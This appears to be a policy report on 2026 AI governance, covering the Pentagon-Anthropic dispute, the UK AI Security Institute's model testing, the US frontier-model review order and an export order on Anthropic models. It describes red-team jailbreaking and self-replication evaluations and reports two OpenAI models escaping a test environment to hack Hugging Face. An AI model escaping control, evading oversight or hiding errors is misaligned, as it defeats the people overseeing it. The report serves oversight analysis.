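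The statement in the defense act is still law, but it sets out a policy, not an explicit prohibition. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which appears to include the 2024 framework. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although it ordered a classified annex that might. Military practice may not have changed. The statement by Biden and Xi was never a treaty and has no means of verification, so its force depends on whether later leaders honor it.

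The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI in nuclear targeting, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban. It is also narrower than the 2024 framework, which covered the information a president relies on. A president with minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning would still make the decision, but with little of the understanding needed for meaningful control.

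### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's reason for refusing the second use. He said fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so this part of the dispute was about future uses.

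On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon relied on two laws for its designations, so the company had to sue in two courts.

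A federal judge in California suspended one designation on March 26. By then the government had narrowed its position, telling the court through the Justice Department that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. In August the judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the department's views on AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

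Anthropic lost the other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to pause the second designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

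The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. Neither concerns the export order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

### Who should set the limits

The government's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Trump's June memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the September opinion, found specifically that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the department believed the contract allowed. Developers do shape what their models will refuse, and a commander might discover a refusal only during an operation.

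Anthropic's side can reply that a supplier knows better than its customer what its product can safely do, and that nobody has to buy the product. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that the Pentagon could have used another supplier, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Instead, the department applied a label that the lawyer said was typically reserved for companies from adversary countries. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also observed that the Pentagon had used a rarely used law instead of ordinary procurement channels. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

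"All lawful purposes" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. No American law bans autonomous weapons. The main restraint on them is a Pentagon directive, so Anthropic was being asked to rely on a rule that its customer could rewrite or waive. But a company can change its own limits too, and Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon in other respects.

The government has a good case for refusing to depend on a supplier that could switch off or alter a system in wartime. That case supports ending the contract or writing a better one more clearly than it supports blacklisting the supplier. Limits set by statute would answer the objection that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI, and would also be harder for the Pentagon to change than a directive.

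### What allies have agreed

Allied governments have agreed on principles for military AI but not on binding rules. The broadest statement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like the Pentagon's directive, it calls for legal reviews, senior oversight, testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February 2023 version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text left that out. The declaration does not provide for inspections or penalties.

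The UN talks have more ambitious goals but have produced less. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. They set up a formal group of experts in 2017. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a preemptive ban, which the United States does not support. The forum works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported in mid-2026 that the talks had not met their core goals, partly because governments still disagreed about how to define an autonomous weapon.

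Allies may have more influence through their territory. American forces need foreign bases and permission to fly over other countries. A host government can attach conditions to both and, as Gallego's letter implies, could withdraw them after a single bad accident.

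## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much less bargaining power with AI companies than the Pentagon, which is a large customer. Its staff test the most capable models, often before their public release, but the institute cannot make a company hand over a model or hold back a release. This voluntary arrangement mostly held until September 2026, when Anthropic released a model without British testing and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had checked them.

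### A research body inside a ministry

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament sets out its duties, so ministers could change its purpose without new legislation.

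The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and some of its senior people came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer as of mid-2026, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. People with this background know how a lab works and what to ask for. Their careers also create a risk of regulatory capture, although nobody has shown that capture has softened any of the institute's findings.

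The institute's current budget is hard to determine because the government's latest funding announcement gives no separate figure for it. According to that announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. Bloomberg considers the institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

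### How an evaluation works

No law requires developers to take part in evaluations, so the institute agrees terms with each developer before an evaluation starts. Google DeepMind, for example, has signed a memorandum of understanding on joint research.

The developer then gives testers access to the model, and the kind of access affects what they can learn. A tester who can use only the public version may learn what the model refuses to do but not what it is able to do. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI (2025) described giving the British testers much more, including versions of a model without guardrails, unpublished details of its safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

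The institute runs two broad kinds of tests. In capability tests, staff set the model tasks and measure how many it completes, often letting it work as an agent with software tools. They run many of these on Inspect, a testing framework that the institute built and gives away. In safeguard tests, staff try to get past the model's protections, as an attacker would. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

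The institute sends its findings to the developer, which can fix a weakness and let the testers attack again. OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering changes. The institute publishes some results itself, and developers summarize others in the documents they release with a model. Much stays private because a full account of a successful attack would help the next attacker. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whether a developer fixed what the testers found.

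At no point does the institute approve a model. A developer can receive a worrying report and release the model the next day.

### A simulated attack on a company network

In April 2026, for example, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The institute first gave it short security puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

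Carrying out a real attack is harder than solving a puzzle because it requires many steps in the right order. The institute therefore also tested models on a simulated corporate network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

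The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, but it could say that weakly defended ones were at risk, which is useful for a government to know before such models spread.

### Trends that bear on human control

Single evaluations soon go out of date, so the institute's trend data may be more valuable. One series tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott,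 2026).

If models can manage one-hour tasks today, an eight-month doubling time implies that in a year they will manage tasks of nearly three hours, while a five-month doubling time implies more than five hours. Longer tasks give an agent more room to go wrong between human checks, so task length measures how much supervision people will have to do without, as well as hacking skill.

A second series of tests measures the skills an AI system would need for self-replication, or copying itself to other computers. A system that can do this could survive an order to switch it off. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests cover separate skills in a controlled setting, so a high score does not mean that a model could escape and keep itself running in the real world.

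The institute also found that on cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download and run a model with a similar ability, and nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

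By late November 2026, the institute's directors had written to warn the prime minister that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes both passages.

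The institute works on remedies as well as measurements. It funds outside researchers who study alignment and ways of controlling AI systems that may not be aligned. In October it published technical guidance on gaps that appear as developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

### Why voluntary access can work

Companies show the institute things they would probably not show a regulator. A firm that might be fined for a weak safeguard has a reason to call its lawyers before it shares the design. When the tester can only report the weakness, the firm risks little by sharing the design and gets free expert criticism. The institute's experience supports this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through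 testing before release.

Safeguards have also improved. By the end of 2025, the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested. But finding one took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Developers had their own reasons to improve safeguards, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

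Voluntary testing is also quick to arrange. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra, whose cyber ability the company rates as "critical", in the same week of September 2026 that it was released. Parliament might have spent years on a statute, and its definition of a "frontier model" might have been obsolete by the time it passed.

The best argument for keeping the institute a research body rather than an inspectorate may be that it helps attract experts. The institute has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Some of them might be less keen to join an inspectorate, where they would spend more time on procedure and less on research. Other governments evidently think the model is worth copying, since similar bodies now exist in ten countries and several national institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software.

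### What happened in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that similar American bodies did get access. Anthropic said only a set of US organizations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

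On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models. A senior official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models.

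The official's account does not fit easily with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American reviewers had already finished with that model. Neither company would say publicly how it had responded. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered models the two had launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. If British testers had not seen those models by then, they had already missed the chance to test them before release.

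By October 11 the White House had reversed course. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, measured from the first reports of the request to those of its reversal. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the disruption lasted nearly six weeks. AI was developing quickly in 2026, so this was a long time for a testing body to be unsure of its access, and models were getting better at the attacks the institute most wanted to study. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI.

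### Would a legal power have helped?

The events of September are weaker evidence that Britain needs a statute than critics of voluntary access might claim. Such a law would most naturally require testing before a company offers a model in Britain, so it would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. Parliament also has little practical means of making an American company send a model abroad against the wishes of the US government.

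The law would have had more force over Opus 5.5 and the other models that the companies launched more widely. The companies could not have sold an untested model to British customers without breaking the law. But they might have responded to contradictory demands from London and Washington by launching later in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find a British law harder to avoid.

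The better argument for legal power is that a company may refuse testing simply because it is inconvenient, with no foreign government involved. At present the institute can only complain, and it may hesitate to complain loudly about a company whose next model it hopes to test. It also can't do anything about a developer that grants access too late for the results to matter. A legal duty to give access by a deadline, with a fine for failing to comply, would deal with both problems.

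Such a duty could damage the trust that makes the present arrangement productive. Britain could instead give the power to a separate regulator and leave the institute as a research body. Developers would still have a reason to work with the institute willingly, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid, where persuasion at the bottom is backed by penalties higher up. Britain currently has only the bottom level.

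Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, suggest that the institute should depend less on early access to models. It could help set standards for private British firms that evaluate AI, and the national accreditation service would then certify those firms. It could also act as a neutral broker in international research on verification, since it belongs to neither AI superpower. These are sensible uses of its staff, but they don't replace access to unreleased models, because a certified private evaluator would also need the developer's permission.

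### The missing bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the new government's King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously. More than two years later, the government does not appear to have introduced such a bill. The institute still had no power to compel access in mid-November 2026, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation.

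The prime minister, Andy Burnham, made human control an explicit national goal on November 30, when he told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Another is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. At home, however, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, but the announcement did not require developers to accept testing.

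The government did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centers and managed IT providers. Organizations covered by the rules would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would protect likely targets of AI-assisted attacks but place few requirements on the developers of the models. It may not protect government services, because an amendment will only commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover them. In November, an attack that Burnham said AI had probably assisted forced services at the work and pensions department offline. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government had also announced plans in October for changes to legislation and for new incident response on AI security.

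Backbenchers have gone much further than ministers. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain. Ministers would also have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it, and limit them. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support. Even if this one did, it would cover only development in Britain, and the models that the institute struggled to access in September came from American companies.

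## The US testing center and the June 2026 order on voluntary review

The US has an AI testing center much like Britain's, but it has less funding and is less stable. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and is now CAISSI. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order, which does not mention the center, gives the key decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military intelligence agency that breaks into foreign communications and helps protect American ones.

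### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Leading AI companies had promised to share details of their models with the government and follow its guidelines on testing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

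Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate was to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, joint research and best practices, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center also renegotiated its two agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

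On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let the center test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. OpenAI has given the British testers similar access.

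The center's latest name, from autumn 2026, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the center hasn't narrowed its work to future systems.

The center gets $10 million a year. If it spent all of that on the five companies with agreements, it would have $2 million for each. The Associated Press puts the budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support.

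### From hands-off to early access

The administration began to change its mind when the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that the British institute tested in April 2026, alarmed officials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched those abilities. By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see each new model first without being able to block it, and that view largely prevailed.

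Trump postponed signing and rejected a draft in May that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order set the period at 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order also requires the drafters of the new process to consult the Commerce Secretary, whom the May draft had left out although the center is part of the Commerce Department.

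### How the order works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with defending computer systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a review process.

Officials first had to develop a classified set of tests measuring how well an AI model can hack. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a threshold that is also classified. A company with a model in development can ask the government whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, the company may give officials access for up to 30 days. The company and the government then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses before attackers have the same tool.

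Under the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to its other trusted partners, although news stories usually describe them as coming before public release. A model could therefore spend 30 days with the government and then more time with the partners before the public sees it. The order doesn't set the length of this second period.

The 30 days apply to covered models, but somebody has to measure a model's hacking ability to learn whether it is covered. A company that wants to find out must presumably give officials either some access to the model or its own test results before the 30 days begin.

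The work falls to many offices:

| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps to write the benchmark and framework; its director sets the threshold |
| Treasury | Helps to write both; leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs |
| CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency | Helps to write both; advises on the threshold; helps hospitals, banks and utilities to get AI-based defenses |
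| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the benchmark, framework and threshold |
| The president's science adviser | Advises on the benchmark, framework and threshold |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework |

The officials whom the NSA director must consult about the threshold do not include anyone from NIST, even though NIST's center had been testing frontier models under agreements since 2024. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, called the NSA's lead role "a significant institutional choice". The firm also pointed out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it normally can when a federal agency sets a standard.

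Under the best-known clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can therefore skip the review, or release a model despite an alarming result.

The clause establishes only that its own section does not authorize licensing. It does not forbid licensing under other laws. Ten days after the review order, the government used its export powers to order restrictions on two Anthropic models, a step that the Brennan Center (2026) thought might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The review order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the company would have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on some other law.

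Refusing may also hurt a company. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that companies that stay out could find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray add that a voluntary practice can become an expected standard of care once most of an industry adopts it. Both are predictions by lawyers with clients to advise, but they describe ordinary commercial pressures. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates it, because companies can skip this review and still legally sell their products, which a licensing regime would not allow.

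### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on August 4 the White House briefed invited companies on the final version. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the participants as well.

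The White House has not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who heard about the briefings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed (the public cannot download it), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, a covered model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a detailed log of everyone who did. Officials from several offices would take part in the review, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

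The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials also defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the tests themselves, but told Mitchell that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right. An attacker, or a developer trying to keep a model just under the threshold, could exploit a published test, but it is hard to see how either could exploit a list of who reviews a model and how a company can dispute the result. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information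 request for the document, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Secrecy also causes practical problems. A smaller developer that officials did not brief has to decide whether to join a program whose terms it cannot read. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders will not learn the reasoning behind any result. Allied governments had no better information, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The White House's September request to hold new models back from the British institute follows the order of access in Section 3, which puts the US government before its partners. If the framework had been published,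 Britain might have known in August to expect such a request.

The NSA hoped for more than the framework covers. In late August, a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not identify the companies taking part.

### What a hacking test leaves out

The tests measure a model's offensive hacking abilities before wide release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Hacking ability is worth measuring, but it is a different property from staying under human control.

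A threshold based on hacking ability would cover a model that is excellent at hacking but stops whenever its operators tell it to. It would not cover a model that hacks poorly but hides mistakes from the people who check its work and sometimes carries on after being told to stop. A government that wanted people to stay in charge should worry more about using the second model in a benefits office.

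The two properties do overlap in the most dramatic cases. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models over about four days. Models with weaker hacking skills might never have got out. A hacking test therefore gives some idea of how far a model could get if it escaped human control, but little idea of how likely it is to try.

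The timing of the review is another weakness. OpenAI's models escaped during testing, but the framework encourages companies to submit nearly finished models. The finished version is the right one to examine if the concern is how customers will use it. By then, though, a company's staff may have been running the model for weeks or months, and an escape like the one in July could already have happened.

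Tests of control would need to check whether a model stops when told, stays within the permissions it has, and behaves the same way when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Such tests are harder to score than a hacking exercise, where the model either gets in or doesn't. Britain's institute measures some of the relevant skills, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. The American center could probably do the same under its own agreements, which are not limited to hacking. The order requires only the hacking benchmark, though the phrase "national security risks" in the August framework might also cover loss of control or help with biological weapons.

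The exclusion of open models is the hardest choice to defend. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the time to find its problems is before release, but the framework provides no review of open models at that stage. Its text also disclaims any restriction on them after release. Officials told companies they might include open models later.

### Who the center answers to

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who had just taken charge when the center announced the May agreements, said then that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". The fired director's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

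The center also stopped publishing its findings. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who told it to stop, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the center publish where possible (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Senator Budd's office (2026) argued mostly on grounds of competitiveness, saying that American companies that build models and benchmarks can use the center's research.

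In October the White House planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from The Information. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

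The official explanation is plausible but incomplete. The June order involves at least six offices, and a company preparing a release needs one answer from them. But coordination does not explain why publication stopped about four months before the reported move.

The vacancy and the missing reports are the best-established facts here. The evidence for the new reporting lines comes from anonymous officials, though accounts from the White House, Commerce and former staff broadly agree. Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Nobody has reported a case of this, but outsiders would have almost no way to notice one while the center publishes nothing. That lack of publication is a better reason for concern than the new reporting lines. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House did not answer specific questions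 and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force.

### Where a testing body should sit

A standards agency such as NIST is well suited to the technical work. It specializes in measurement, can publish results, and doesn't punish companies, so they have less reason to hide things from it. It is also a natural partner for foreign institutes. But a small unit in a large department has little influence in Washington. The center has operated on $10 million, lost directors quickly, and stopped publishing when White House officials told it to. The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, which is an awkward fit with a center that may have to report that a leading American product is dangerous.

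The NSA knows far more about hacking than NIST does. It can compare a model with what foreign spies can already do, and it has secure places to keep the model. But it also has an interest in the result, because it breaks into foreign networks. It may find the software flaws a model discovers useful, and so may not want everyone to fix them right away. The public and most of Congress could not check its judgments because of secrecy. Ropes & Gray expects that developers abroad may hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency, or that their own governments may object.

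Moving testing into the White House would put it near the people who can act on a bad result and settle disputes between departments. Some people told the Associated Press that the center might gain prominence and money there. The risk is that the same officials would both judge models and promote the industry. In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar and tasked him with coordinating efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology. An unfavorable test result could look like an obstacle to that task. The next president could also end a White House arrangement.

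*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The president can still control a civilian agency, as the center's own history shows. An independent one would have its own budget, a legal duty to publish and a head with a fixed term. Only Congress could create such an agency, and it has been slow to pass any AI law. The Supreme Court has also limited how far Congress can protect agency heads, ruling in 2020 that a president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Independence from the president also would not prevent regulatory capture by the companies, which would still employ most of the people qualified to work at the agency.

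The NSA could keep the classified hacking tests while a civilian center ran the other tests, including tests of whether models stay under control. A statute would require the civilian center to publish what it safely could. The White House would coordinate the two without being able to edit the results. Britain faces a similar choice over whether to separate research from enforcement. For the American center, a duty to publish is probably worth more than a move within government, because it would help to expose political interference whichever agency housed the center.

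## The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary review of frontier models and said it gave the government no power to license them. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a license before providing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the license requirement as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes, gave officials something close to the suspension power that Kennedy proposed in 2025.

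### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

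Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then reported a weakness in the models' safeguards, and their report prompted the order. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the report during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke with Bessent that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

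Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take them down and offered no details of the threat. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarized Politico's reporting, describes three calls in which Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the models. Both sides could be describing the same calls, which officials may have seen as a negotiation and Anthropic as an ultimatum because they came with a deadline.

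The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, but the talks had stalled by the next day, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On June 18, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), requested answers by June 26.

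On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 he ended the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

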